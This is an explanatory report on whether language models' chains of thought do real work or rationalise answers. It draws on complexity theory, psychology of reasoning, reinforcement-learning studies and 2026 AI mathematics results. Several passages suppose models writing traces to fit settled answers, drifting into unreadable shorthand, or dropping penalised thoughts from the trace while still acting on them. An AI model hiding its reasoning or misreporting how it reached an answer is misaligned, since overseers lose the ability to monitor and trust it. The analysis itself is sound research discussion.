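With a chain of thought, the range of problems depends on how many tokens the model can write. Let *t*(*n*) be that number, and let CoT(*t*(*n*)) be the class of problems that some transformer can solve with it. TIME and SPACE are the classes of problems that a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer with a tape for memory, can solve within a given number of steps or a given amount of tape, up to a constant factor. Then

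TIME(*t*(*n*)) ⊆ CoT(*t*(*n*)) ⊆ SPACE(*t*(*n*) + log *n*),

and, ignoring logarithmic factors, CoT(*t*(*n*)) ⊆ TIME(*t*(*n*)² + *n*²).

Writing *t* tokens is enough to do anything a Turing machine can do in *t* steps, but not for tasks that need much more than *t* units of memory or *t*² + *n*² steps.

| Tokens written | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | At most the problems that need only logarithmic memory. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem where so few tokens help |
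| About *n* | Every finite automaton, including the cups |
| About *n*² | Whether a route exists between two places in a network of one-way streets |
| Any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the class P, the problems a Turing machine can solve in a number of steps that is at most a power of *n* |

Merrill and Sabharwal prove the first inclusion by having the transformer simulate a Turing machine, writing one token for each step. The token records the machine's new state, the symbols it wrote and the directions it moved. To read a position on the tape, the transformer looks back for the latest token that changed it. The chain of thought is therefore a complete log of the computation, and each step depends on it.

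The memory limit comes from the reverse simulation, in which a Turing machine imitates the transformer. The machine has to store only the input and the tokens written so far, because it can recompute the activations from them as needed. So any information that one pass makes available to the next is either in the text or can be computed from it.

The construction assumes an idealised form of attention (the mechanism by which a transformer uses information from earlier positions) and slightly modified layers. The upper limits hold without these assumptions. Merrill and Sabharwal also warn that a transformer that could in principle use written steps may not learn to use them well. This weakens the case that a chain of thought will help in practice. It doesn't weaken the case that some problems are impossible without one, because training can't overcome a limit on what the network can compute.

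If the standard conjectures hold, a model that solves such a problem correctly at every input length must be passing intermediate results through the tokens it writes. On the longer inputs, it can't have computed the answer before writing the reasoning, so the rationalisation claim is false for these problems.

The theorems can seem to apply more often than they do, because they are about inputs that grow without limit. A network could combine the cup swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, so 1,000 swaps would take only ten rounds. A model with a hundred layers might be able to do that in one pass, if it had learned the method. The theorems also concern getting every case right, so a model can still guess correctly some of the time. Researchers therefore have to measure whether a particular model needs its trace for a particular question.

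### Tokens that carry information, and words that mean something

These theorems are not enough to support Bubeck's claim. They show that the tokens must carry information, but that information need not be what the words mean in English. The model tracking the cups could write their order as "red, blue, green, white, black", or it could assign each of the 120 orders a number or a sentence about the weather. The proof holds in each case, as long as later passes decode the text in the same way. Merrill, who also worked on the experiments with dots, told Quanta Magazine, "There’s no guarantee the chain of thought has to be meaningful in any sense."

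The best reply is that language models can already use words in their ordinary sense when reinforcement learning begins, because they first train on human writing. In that writing, a line such as "the hypotenuse is 13" comes before calculations that use 13. A private code is harder to start, because the model gains nothing from writing it until it can also read it. The small maze networks that did well with swapped logs had never seen human writing, so they had no ordinary meanings to start from.

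There is some evidence that models use the meaning of the text in their context. Understanding AI reports that Xiao Ma, a researcher at the University of Michigan, got the publicly available GPT-5.5 to disprove Erdős's conjecture by giving it a small hint. Such a hint helps only if the model can use its meaning. The model's own trace is in the same context as the hint, and it would be strange if the model could use a sentence about number fields written by a person but not the same sentence in its own trace.

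But this argument is about where training starts, and words in the trace could lose their ordinary meanings as training goes on. Rewarding only the final answer does not prevent this, and in one of the maze networks, valid logs became rarer as the answers improved. If developers also penalised long traces, the model would save tokens by using abbreviations that nobody else could read. If they penalised it for writing certain thoughts, it might learn to leave them out of the trace and still act on them. A different kind of network could pass its activations straight back to the bottom layer and do long serial calculations without writing any words. The theorems would then no longer show that it needs to write its reasoning down.

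Outsiders can't easily check how far any of this has gone in the strongest models, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their raw traces. The unit distance summary can't show this either, because rewriting the original trace in ordinary mathematical English would have removed any private shorthand it contained.

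## The case that people do the same

Even if the sceptics are right about language models, their description sets models apart from people only if people reason differently. Many psychologists, philosophers and scientists have argued that people reason in the same way.

### Cats and apes

Edward Thorndike's *Animal Intelligence* (1898) reported experiments that the psychologist Eliot Hearst describes as the first deliberate and extended ones on animal learning. Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes that opened when they pulled a loop or pressed a lever, and timed how long each cat took to reach the food outside. At first a cat scratched and bit at everything until it opened the box by accident. Over many trials the useless movements dropped out and the times fell, gradually and with many setbacks. Thorndike argued that a cat that had understood the mechanism would have become fast suddenly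 and stayed fast. He concluded that success had strengthened whatever movement came before it. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards works on much the same principle.

Wolfgang Köhler, who studied chimpanzees on Tenerife between 1913 and 1920, thought they could solve problems by what he called *insight* rather than by trial and error. In the tasks Gary Cziko (1995) describes in *The Development and Functioning of Thought*, an ape had to stack boxes under a hanging banana, rake in a banana with a stick, or fit two rods together to make a longer one. Often it stopped, seemed to look the situation over, and then carried out the whole solution without a break. Chickens that had to walk around a barrier to reach food rushed about and succeeded only when they happened to reach a spot from which they could see the way round.

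But a solver who pauses may be searching mentally. Köhler later discussed a puzzle about a rectangle with one corner at the centre of a circle and the opposite corner on the circumference, in which the task is to find the length of the diagonal joining the other two corners. The answer is obvious once somebody draws the second diagonal, because that line is a radius and the two diagonals are equal. Köhler asked what makes people draw this line before they know that it will help, and he had no good answer. Cziko's answer is that the mind produces one rearrangement of the figure after another until it recognises one that works. This is possible, but a solver who thought of the right line first could equally have paused. Thorndike could watch his cats' failed attempts, but nobody could see whether the apes were mentally trying and rejecting solutions.

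### What Campbell meant by "blind"

In 1960, the American psychologist Donald Campbell turned this idea into a general theory, arguing that every real gain in knowledge comes from *blind variation and selective retention*. Something produces variations, a test picks out the ones that work, and some kind of memory keeps them. On this view, thinking is trial and error on a mental model of the world. Somebody who wants to fit a piano into the living room can imagine moving the sofa, notice that the piano would block the bookcase, and imagine another arrangement.

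"Blind" here means only that the solver chose the variation without already knowing it would work. This is a weaker condition than randomness. The solver who went through the Game of 24 in a fixed order was searching blindly, though not randomly, because the order was unrelated to where the solution lay.

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton has been the theory's most prolific defender. Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, admits that he was wrong to equate blind variations with random ones in his earlier work. He now describes an idea by three numbers between 0 and 1. The first, *p*, is the probability that the idea comes to mind at the start. The second, *u*, is how useful it turns out to be, and the third, *v*, is how much the person knew about its usefulness beforehand. Its creativity is

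*c* = (1 − *p*) × *u* × (1 − *v*),

and it is blind to the extent that *v* is close to 0. When James Watson used models to find how the four bases of DNA fit together, he knew that one of four combinations had to work but not which, so *v* was about ¼ for each. For somebody applying the formula for quadratic equations, *v* is 1 and the creativity is 0.

This definition makes part of the theory true automatically. Since 1 − *v* is a factor in *c*, no idea can be creative unless it is at least partly blind. Simonton concedes that the theory now looks like a tautology, but says it still makes testable predictions. The best known is that a creator's ratio of successes to attempts doesn't depend on how many attempts the creator makes. Several studies have challenged this. The prediction is also about finished works, whereas Campbell was writing about single thoughts, and Simonton now calls the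 shift from thoughts to works misleading. So even if the prediction held, it would reveal little about how people think.

### Heuristics, and where they come from

The main objection comes from Newell and Simon, who argued in *Human Problem Solving* (1972) that people use rules of thumb, or *heuristics*, to cut the search tree in advance. One of these is *means-ends analysis*. The solver compares the present situation with the goal, picks out an important difference, and looks for an action that reduces it. If something prevents the action, removing the obstacle becomes a subgoal. In their example, a parent wants to take a child to nursery school. The difference is the distance to the school, which driving would reduce. The car won't start without a new battery, so the parent plans to get one from a repair shop, without considering the thousands of other possible actions.

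Campbell had already replied to this kind of objection when he discussed the Logic Theorist, an early program by Newell, Simon and a colleague that proved theorems in logic. The blog post *Blind Variation as Heuristics that May Fail?* (2020) quotes him on one of its heuristics, which was to keep any step that made an expression more similar to the target and discard any that made it less similar. Campbell agreed that this greatly reduced the search, but it also ruled out roundabout solutions, in which the similarity must first decrease. Köhler's detour task requires such a solution because the animal must walk away from the food to reach it. An animal that strictly followed the heuristic would stay at the barrier.

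Campbell replied that a good heuristic is "already achieved wisdom", which somebody, or evolution, gained through earlier trial and selection. Cziko's example is a mechanic who doesn't check the muffler when an engine won't start, because he has learned from experience where not to look. Campbell also argued that "restraints on the search space do not explain novel solutions", because heuristics only narrow the options, and the solver still has to try those that remain without knowing which will work.

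Both points seem right, but they leave out how much is left to search. Campbell would call both solvers' searches in the Game of 24 blind, although the difference between them is what Gowers and other critics of language models care about. Simonton goes further and lists means-ends analysis among the procedures that generate blind variations. On this reading, Newell and Simon's objection no longer counts against the theory, and the theory rules out very little.

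The philosopher Maria Kronfeldner (2009), in *Darwinian ‘blind’ hypothesis formation revisited*, traces much of the argument to three meanings of "blind":

- **Random:** every variation is equally likely.
- **Undirected:** whether a variation occurs doesn't depend on whether it would be useful.
- **Unjustified:** nobody knows in advance that the variation will work.

Genetic mutations are undirected, though not all equally likely. Human hypotheses are usually unjustified, but Kronfeldner argues that they are directed. August Kekulé used much the same knowledge of chemistry to come up with the idea that the benzene molecule is a ring and to judge it, so ideas likely to pass the test were more likely to occur to him. Experts also do better than novices on problems in their own field, which supports the same conclusion.

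Edward Stein and Peter Lipton (1989) tried to save the comparison with evolution by likening heuristics to the existing organs from which new ones evolve. An animal's present body, like a heuristic, makes some variations possible and rules out others. Kronfeldner answers that the body's limits come from past environments, whereas a chemist's ideas respond to the problem in front of him. This difference seems real, and it makes human thought more guided than evolution. Simonton accepts that knowledge guides problem solving, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about whether to call the process blind.

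It is harder to establish how little searching people can do. *Reasoning is not search*, a forum post by a chess player, goes through a winning combination from one of his online games. He needed to move a rook so that his bishop could attack. Most of the rook's moves allowed a particular defence, so he looked for those that prevented it, found three, and played one that sacrificed the rook. He was struck by "how little 'tree search' is going on", and thinks that people mostly reason by finding constraints until almost nothing is left to search. A commenter replied that a chess program also searches little if it happens to examine the best moves first. The player also wrote his account a couple of months after the game, so he may have forgotten moves that he considered for half a second and dropped.

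### The tidy version

Philosophers of science have long distinguished finding an idea from defending it. Hans Reichenbach, in *Experience and Prediction* (1938), called these the *context of discovery* and the *context of justification*. How a mathematician came upon a theorem is a question for psychology, but whether it follows from the axioms is a matter of logic and doesn't depend on whether the idea came from a calculation or a dream.

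The biologist Peter Medawar argued in *Is the scientific paper a fraud?* (1964) that scientific papers misrepresent the thinking behind them, though he did not accuse scientists of inventing facts. In the results section, the author pretends to have collected facts with an empty mind, and only in the discussion asks whether they mean anything. Medawar said that scientists actually begin with a guess, which determines what experiments they do and what they notice. He proposed putting the discussion first.

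The French philosopher Paul Souriau suggested in 1881 that inventors deceive themselves too. As Cziko quotes him, an inventor who thinks he succeeded without effort has forgotten "all of the false leads" in the joy of success. The mathematician Henri Poincaré gave the best-known account of what such false leads might be like. One night, after drinking black coffee, he lay awake and felt ideas collide until pairs locked together. He believed the unconscious mind blindly forms great numbers of combinations and lets through only the few that appeal to a mathematician's sense of beauty.

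Poincaré's picture is very close to what sceptics suspect language models do, which is to run a wide hidden search and then present a neat result. But by his own account the rejected combinations never reach consciousness, so he could not have observed them. He inferred a vast blind search from the few ideas he noticed.

In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis (2026) remembers discovery differently from Poincaré. He describes a theorem that he knew was true, and could easily prove, as soon as he thought of it. The hard part was sensing that there should be "something like" this theorem and finding the definitions that would make it easy to state. His conviction came before the proof, which fits the rationalisation claim, but he mentions no wide search. His recollection is no better as evidence than Poincaré's, and the difference between them suggests either that discoveries happen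 in different ways or that mathematicians remember them differently.

A proof written after the idea also differs from a rationalisation. It isn't presented as an account of how its author found the theorem, and mathematicians know that it leaves out the dead ends. It can also fail, and then the author has to give up the theorem or repair it. A chain of thought looks more like a scientist's notebook than her published paper, because it seems to record the work as it happens. If a model's trace was written to fit a settled answer, a reader who takes it for a notebook is misled about how the model reached that answer, in a way that a reader of proofs is not. Medawar's complaint therefore only partly supports the comparison.

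### Reasons for other people

In *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), the psychologist Hugo Mercier and the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber argued that reasoning evolved mainly so that people could persuade others and judge others' arguments. In their view, people reach most conclusions by intuition, whose workings they can't see, and produce reasons when they have to defend those conclusions. This would explain why people readily find arguments for their own side but rarely look for flaws in them.

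One piece of evidence is a puzzle with four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the task is to choose which cards you must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, since a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could. Only about one person in ten gets this right alone, but most small groups do after discussing it. People who argue poorly for a bad answer can still recognise a good argument for a better one. So even if reasons seldom produce a person's first conclusion, they can change someone else's mind and so change the final answer.

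This theory doesn't fully match Campbell's. He described a search followed by selection, whereas an intuition may arrive with no search at all, so someone could accept either theory and reject the other.

The psychologist Fiery Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, argues that making up reasons afterwards can also be useful to the person who does it. He calls such explanations a useful fiction. Much of what people do comes from habit, instinct or social norms, which contain information that people have never put into words. When they invent beliefs that would have made an action sensible, they may recover some of that information. Suppose a woman habitually walks home the long way because of some unpleasant evenings she no longer remembers. Asked why, she says that the short way isn't safe. She didn't choose her route because of this belief, so her explanation is a rationalisation.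 The belief may still be true, and she can now use it to warn a visitor.

Researchers disagree about how often rationalisations are useful. The commentary *Hard domains, biased rationalizations, and unanswered empirical questions* (2020) accepts that rationalisation may bring hidden intuitions into the open, but argues that Cushman goes much too far in holding that it is mostly right on average. The psychologist Tom Stafford, in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, questions how common rationalisation is, which is a matter for experiments on how people explain their own choices.

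If Cushman is right, a reason that a model composes after reaching its answer could also be informative. The answer may rest on patterns that training selected because they work, and a reason that fits the answer may describe those patterns correctly. This would help a reader who wants to know whether the answer is true, but not one who reads the trace to find out what the model relied on.

### How far the comparison goes

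The parity argument is strongest against the inference that models don't really reason because they try things until one works and then justify it. If people do the same, then by that inference they don't really reason either. Most critics would rather give up the inference than accept that conclusion. They can still argue that models lack something else, such as the sense of direction that Gowers calls a nose.

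The argument does not show that models and people work alike, because the shared description is so broad. Cziko applies it to *E. coli*, which swims straight while conditions improve and otherwise tumbles and sets off in a new direction. It has no memory, so it may try the same wrong direction twice. This is trial and error too, but nobody would take it as evidence about how bacteria compare with mathematicians. Campbell's reply about heuristics is equally broad. A language model's habits also come from earlier trial and selection, during training, so his theory would cover both a model that chose very well and one that hardly chose at all.

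Another reason tidy explanations are weak evidence that models and people reason alike is that models learned from tidied-up writing, so they would probably produce similar explanations whatever went on inside them. People may tidy their reasoning to persuade others, as Mercier and Sperber think, while models do it because they imitate their training texts.

Judging how alike human and model reasoning are requires evidence about the process, and the three views disagree on five questions about it. The table simplifies the views, and few researchers would accept every answer in a column. Gowers, for instance, takes a position mainly on the first two questions.

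| Question | Models search, then explain | The written reasoning does the work | People do the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well do models choose what to try? | Poorly, and speed makes up for it | Well enough to build on their own results | Imperfectly, like people facing a new problem |
| Do people and models search alike when researchers record both? | No, people rule out far more in advance | Largely, if models reason as people do | Yes, at least in outline |
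| Is the answer fixed before the model writes its reasoning? | Often | Not when the problem needs many steps in sequence | Often, and people's answers are too |
| Are a model's stated reasons the real ones? | Not reliably | Mostly | Not reliably |
| Are people's stated reasons any better? | Yes, if the contrast with people is to hold | The view doesn't depend on this | Not by much |

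## Whether models search blindly or with guidance

Suppose a model chooses each token from a vocabulary of 100,000. A 100-token answer is then one of 100,000^100, or 10^500, possible strings. People can word a solution in many ways, so many of these strings may be correct. But even if 100 of the 100,000 tokens were acceptable at every position, a program that picked tokens at random would succeed only once in 10^300 attempts, more than any computer could make.

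Now take a model that gets the problem right once in 1,000 attempts. Most people would call it bad at the problem. Yet each of its attempts is 10^297 times more likely to succeed than random typing, and

pass@1000 = 1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%,

so a thousand attempts will probably include a correct one. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, also note that random typing would find the right path eventually but is infeasible in practice. They let their models write up to 16,384 tokens, and the number of strings of that length has more than 80,000 digits.

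This rules out literal brute force, but it doesn't refute Gowers, because nearly all of the improvement over random typing could come from writing sentences that make sense. A model could write flawless English and algebra and still choose its methods at random. The open questions are how much models' choices of method improve on random ones, and where their guidance comes from.

### Chess as a scale

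Very strong chess players differ enormously in how much they search. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so looking twelve moves ahead (six by each side) without pruning means examining 35^12, or about 3 × 10^18, positions. The table gives rough figures for a three-minute move, except in the last row, where the player needs much less time.

| Player | Positions examined before a move | Where the guidance comes from |
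|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 | About 36 billion | Rules for judging positions that its makers wrote and tuned |
| AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program from 2017 | About 11 million | A neural network trained on games against itself |
| A strong human player | Some dozens, seldom many more than a hundred | Study and experience |
| A network that Google DeepMind trained in 2024 to play without explicit search | Only the one on the board | Billions of scores from a program that does search |

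Even Deep Blue skipped lines that could not affect its choice. AlphaZero examined about 3,000 times fewer positions than Deep Blue and played better, because its network was much better at choosing which moves to examine.

The 2024 network scores each legal move once and plays the highest-scoring one, and it reached grandmaster strength in fast online games against people. It may still work out short sequences of moves inside a forward pass. It was trained on about 15 billion scores that Stockfish, a conventional chess program, produced by searching. So most of the search took place before the game started, and training stored the results in the network. Campbell likewise thought heuristics were the product of earlier trial and error.

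A language model could have acquired its guidance in the same way. People searched a great deal before they wrote the proofs and programs it trained on. Reinforcement learning adds the model's own search and rewards the attempts that succeed.

### Whether reinforcement learning finds new paths

Researchers disagree about whether that second stage gives a model new ways of solving problems or only makes it use its existing ones more often.

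Yue and colleagues tested this by comparing *base models*, which have learned to continue text but have had no reinforcement learning, with the same models after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They gave both versions the same problems and measured pass@k for increasing *k*. The mathematics tests used several Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. Other tests covered programming and questions about pictures.

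With one attempt per problem, the trained versions did better. As the number of attempts, *k*, reached the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them on every benchmark. On the Minerva problem set, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at *k* = 128. Base models also overtook two models trained with other recipes, although the trained model had been far ahead on a hard competition exam with one attempt per problem.

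A made-up example with two problems shows how the curves can cross. Suppose the base model solves problem A in 10% of its attempts and problem B in 1%. After training, it solves A in 60% and B never. With one attempt per problem, the trained model's average success rate is 30% and the base model's is 5.5%. But because the trained model never solves B, its average can never exceed 50%. With 18 or more attempts per problem, the base model has the higher average pass@k, and with 256 attempts its average is 96%.

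Training could make the model lose its ability to solve problem B. In one experiment, Yue and colleagues had the model write eight responses to each problem before each update. If only 1% of its responses to problem B are correct, all eight will be wrong 92% of the time, leaving no correct response to reinforce. Updates from other problems still change the network, and they may make correct responses to problem B even rarer.

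Several further results fit this explanation:

- On the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics competition, the trained model solved hardly any problems that the base model never solved.
- The base model assigned high probabilities to the trained model's responses, though this test covered only two problems.
- During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

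Yue and colleagues checked whether the base models were guessing the final numbers by reading the traces for the hardest grade-school problems that each model solved. At least one trace was correct throughout for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. The curves also crossed in the programming tests, where guessing is almost impossible because a program has to pass a series of checks.

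These results suggest that training narrows a search the model could already carry out. Training makes good paths more likely and drops others, including some that led to solutions. This counts as pruning by the definition used here, so the results weaken Gowers's argument that rewarding only final answers gives a model no reason to prune. The reward does favour a model that picks a good path on its first attempt. But pass@k counts whole attempts, and one long attempt can contain many dead ends, which the reward doesn't penalise.

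The claim that the paths were "already there" also needs care, because random typing would eventually produce any proof. Yue and colleagues reply that their base models succeeded within 128 or 1,024 attempts, a practical number. That is a fair reply, but it makes the finding a matter of degree. The finding also depends on how long the training lasts and what problems it uses.

In a 2025 study known as ProRL, however, Liu and colleagues found that prolonged reinforcement learning enabled a model to solve tasks that the base model could not solve even with many attempts. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite this study in *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning* and accept that it limits the "already there" reading to the training methods and durations that researchers have tested.

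The two findings can be reconciled. Suppose a solution needs five steps, and the base model has a one in ten chance of getting each step right. It will find the whole solution on average once in 100,000 attempts, so 256 attempts will almost certainly miss it. If training on easier problems raises the chance for each step to one in two, the model will succeed about once in 32 attempts. Training has only made steps the model could already take more likely, but the complete solution is new in practice.

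Sun and colleagues also ran their own test of whether search software wrapped around a base model could reproduce the scores of its trained version. The software could vary how randomly the model chose tokens, explore several branching continuations, or rewrite parts of a response. Their main test used a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on 500 mathematics problems, with budgets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 attempts.

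When both versions used the same method and the same number of attempts, the base model was clearly behind with few attempts. It matched the trained model under none of 24 sampling methods with up to four attempts, under 2 with eight, and under 13 with sixteen. When the researchers let it use any of the search methods, its range of scores included the trained model's score for every number of attempts tested.

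With so many methods to choose from, some match was likely by chance. Sun and colleagues therefore looked for a simple rule connecting the two budgets, and found

*N*_base ≈ α · *N*_RL^β,

where *N*_RL is the trained model's number of attempts, *N*_base is the number the base model needs to match it, and α and β are constants that depend on the model and the kind of problem. In the main case, the rule's predictions were off by 3.4 percentage points on average. They were off by 3.3 to 4.9 points for models that the researchers added after fitting it, and by about 5 points on four benchmarks they hadn't used for the fitting.

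They cautiously interpret this as "internalized search", meaning that training lets a model reach in a few ordinary attempts what the base model can reach only through search. The 2024 chess network relates to Stockfish in the same way. They stress that similar scores don't show that the trained network searches internally. One run of an elaborate external search method can also use far more computation than an ordinary attempt.

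The dispute has limited bearing on whether models search blindly, because on either reading the trained model is better guided than the base model, and the base model was already far from blind. But these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters and fairly simple training recipes, so they provide little evidence about how much the strongest models of 2026 gained from reinforcement learning.

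### Puzzles with a short way and a long way

Pass@k treats each attempt as a single unit, but Gowers's claim is also about what happens within an attempt. Han, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Creativity or Brute Force?*, came closer to examining this by using puzzles that can be solved either with an insight or by checking cases one by one. They took the 250 hardest mathematics puzzles and the 250 hardest logic puzzles from the website Braingle, removed the badly worded ones, and gave the rest to seven language models. They had one of these models, OpenAI's o3, judge whether each solution used brute force, which they defined as a simple, exhaustive search through the possibilities.

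In one puzzle, Sandy and Sue each have a whole number of dollars, at most a million. If Sue gives Sandy a certain sum, they will have the same amount. If Sandy gives Sue that sum instead, Sue will have twice as much as Sandy. Moving the first digit of Sue's original amount to the end gives Sandy's original amount.

Given an ordinary prompt, o3 worked out from the first two conditions that the amounts are in the ratio 7 to 5. It then wrote that "a direct check" gives $538,461 for Sue and $384,615 for Sandy. 142,857 pairs of whole numbers within the limit have that ratio, so no person would do such a check by hand.

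The researchers also tried a prompt saying that a brute-force solution would get no credit. This time o3 expressed the digit move in algebra. If Sue's amount has *n* digits, starting with *d* and continuing with *R*, then Sandy's amount is 10*R* + *d*, and the ratio gives

*R* = *d* × (5 × 10^(*n*−1) − 7) / 65.

The bracket is never divisible by 5 when *n* is at least 2, so *d* has to be 5. That leaves only the lengths from two to six digits to try, and six works. The model could find this shorter method, but it had used the longer one when nothing discouraged it from doing so, much as Gowers would expect of a solver for whom checking takes little effort.

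The table gives the percentage of solutions that used brute force, according to o3's judgement, for four of the seven models.

| Model | Mathematics, ordinary prompt | Mathematics, no brute force, with hint | Logic, ordinary prompt | Logic, no brute force, with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 40.8 | 35.6 | 38.8 | 32.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.1 | 17.4 | 21.2 | 17.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 20.0 | 14.4 | 16.5 | 12.8 |
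| OpenAI o3 | 13.0 | 6.9 | 17.9 | 6.0 |

The human solutions on the website used brute force for about 13% of the mathematics puzzles and 10% of the logic puzzles. So o3's rate in mathematics was close to the human rate, though it mostly used brute force on different puzzles. On 9.5% of the puzzles, o3 used brute force and the human solution did not, while on 7.5% only the human solution used it.

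Even without a hint, the warning about credit halved o3's rate of brute force in mathematics, from 13.0% to 6.3%. The model's accuracy stayed at 79.6%, so it evidently hadn't needed the extra brute force to get the right answers. Models also used brute force more often on puzzles whose human solution they could not summarise correctly, which suggests that it is partly a fallback for when a model can't find the insight.

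Models can also search in a poor order. In a puzzle about a six-digit number, one long and wordy clue asks the solver to add up all six rotations of the number. That sum is always 111,111 times the sum of the digits, so the clue quickly cuts down the candidates. The human solution starts with it. o3 left it until last, so it had a much longer list to check, and it added up the rotations one by one. Han and colleagues suspect that o3 ranks clues by how long or complicated they look, but one case isn't enough to establish that.

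Models in the study varied a lot in how much guidance they used, and the better ones of 2025 usually didn't need exhaustive search. Han and colleagues conclude that brute force becomes rarer as models become larger and more capable. Size alone doesn't explain the pattern, though, because DeepSeek V3 is far larger than the three smallest models in the study and still had the highest rate of brute force in mathematics. Its rate was about twice that of R1, which DeepSeek made from the same base model through heavy reinforcement learning. This fits the idea that such training concentrates the search.

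It also fits another explanation. The judge saw only the solutions that the models presented, which may not include everything they tried. When Han and colleagues tried to count the steps, they found that R1 often gave little more than a final answer. A model with a hidden trace can search there and then present a neat solution, and the warning about credit is an incentive to do so. In the neat version of the Sandy and Sue puzzle, o3 substitutes *n* = 6 and *d* = 5 without explaining where they came from. The human solutions have the same weakness, since puzzle setters don't usually post their failed attempts. The percentages therefore compare what models and people wrote down, and are weaker evidence of how they searched.

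### Four thousand problems, mostly with one prompt

Open mathematical problems are a harder test than puzzles, because they may not have short solutions that somebody already knows. In September 2026, the Oxford computer scientist Leslie Ann Goldberg wrote in *Mathematics and AI* that it had become possible to solve some difficult research problems with a single prompt along the lines of "Solve problem X" and "Don't give up", including some that she had tried and failed to solve herself.

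On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 open problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) says that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases.

The amount of computation puts a rough limit on how widely the model could have searched. Each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use on average, which Leech and colleagues convert, very roughly, to 1–20 million tokens. If trying out an idea takes 1,000 tokens, somewhat more than a page of text, the model could try 1,000–20,000 ideas per problem. With ten options at each step, 20,000 attempts cover every path to a depth of only four steps, so the model must have chosen which paths to try if it found anything deeper.

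Three years earlier, Google DeepMind had used a much wider search to achieve a similar success with a language model, making progress on the cap-set problem. The model needed "a couple of million suggestions", according to the programmer Simon Willison (2023), and each was a piece of code that other software ran and scored. By contrast, OpenAI estimated that the tokens for its ten results of August 2026 would cost roughly $2,000 in total, as quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge.

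These figures are incomplete. The model can try thousands of things in its trace after a single prompt. More than nine in ten of the October problems yielded no result, so the published papers show only the cases where the model's choices worked out. The most famous result of the release, on the Riemann hypothesis, did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure and may have taken far more computation.

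The title of the newsletter essay *Brute intelligence* is a good name for what these systems seem to do. An agent produces dozens or hundreds of educated hypotheses, tests them, adjusts and continues, which this report calls guided search. The essay contrasts this with the proverbial monkeys at typewriters.

### A counterexample is easy to check and hard to guess

The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture looks at first like a result that brute force could produce. The conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to turn several numbers into several others. It says that if a certain determinant, built from the map's derivatives, is a nonzero constant, then another polynomial map reverses the first. Refuting it takes only one map that meets this condition but sends two different points to the same place. Anyone with algebra software can check such a map quickly.

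An easy check doesn't make it possible to find such a map by blind search. A map in three variables, with polynomials of degree at most seven, has 360 coefficients. Even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be 3^360, or about 10^171, maps to try. This count only illustrates the scale, but with so many candidates, something has to direct the search to a tiny fraction of them.

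Mathematicians' limited comments on the discovery agree with this. According to the earlier account of the Jacobian result, the AI seems to have combined learned intuition with extensive computation, but it's unclear how much each contributed. Gowers doesn't discuss how the model found the counterexample.

### Proofs that cover every case

By the end of November, the most famous AI results had shifted from counterexamples to proofs. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) describes how the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced on 20 November a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found working with Claude. He published it with 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. The hypothesis is that all the "nontrivial" zeros of a certain function, which govern how the prime numbers are spaced, lie on one line. Braverman (2026), in *Owning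 Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, also counts proofs of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which extends the claim to a family of functions, among the recent results.

Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the question of whether P equals NP that had been open since the 1970s. The proofs show that no method using a polynomial number of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of a matrix. Because this result covers every such method, nobody could prove it by testing methods one at a time.

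Long proofs like these are stronger evidence of guidance than a counterexample. If a proof depends on 100 choices, each between two reasonable options, there are 2^100, or about 10^30, possible paths. Lean can reject invalid steps, but it can't detect the many valid steps that lead nowhere. A solver could make the search manageable by splitting the proof into 100 smaller claims and trying 1,000 ideas on each, which takes only 100,000 attempts. But the solver would have to choose claims that are both true and useful, which requires judgement that a blind searcher lacks.

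For the Riemann hypothesis, some of that judgement may have come from Alpöge. The October release is better evidence about models working alone. One of its papers proves that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether the equation has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had been stuck because the obvious strategy required a certain kind of formula to pick out the whole numbers among the fractions, and nobody could find one. The model's 62-page proof doesn't need such a formula, and relies on two other new results from the same release. The paper doesn't report how many other approaches the model tried first.

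### What has become of Gowers's August observations

These results make two of Gowers's observations out of date. He wrote that the most famous AI successes were nearly all examples or counterexamples, and that the strongest theorems models had proved were mostly not on the level of their strongest counterexamples. He had correctly warned that his post might soon be of interest mainly as a record of early August 2026.

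Two counts confirm the change. Leech and colleagues classify 78 of OpenAI's 372 October results, or 21%, as counterexamples. In early December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in six months. Among the top 300, a fifth of the AI results were counterexamples, slightly less than the quarter among results that people had produced over the past decade.

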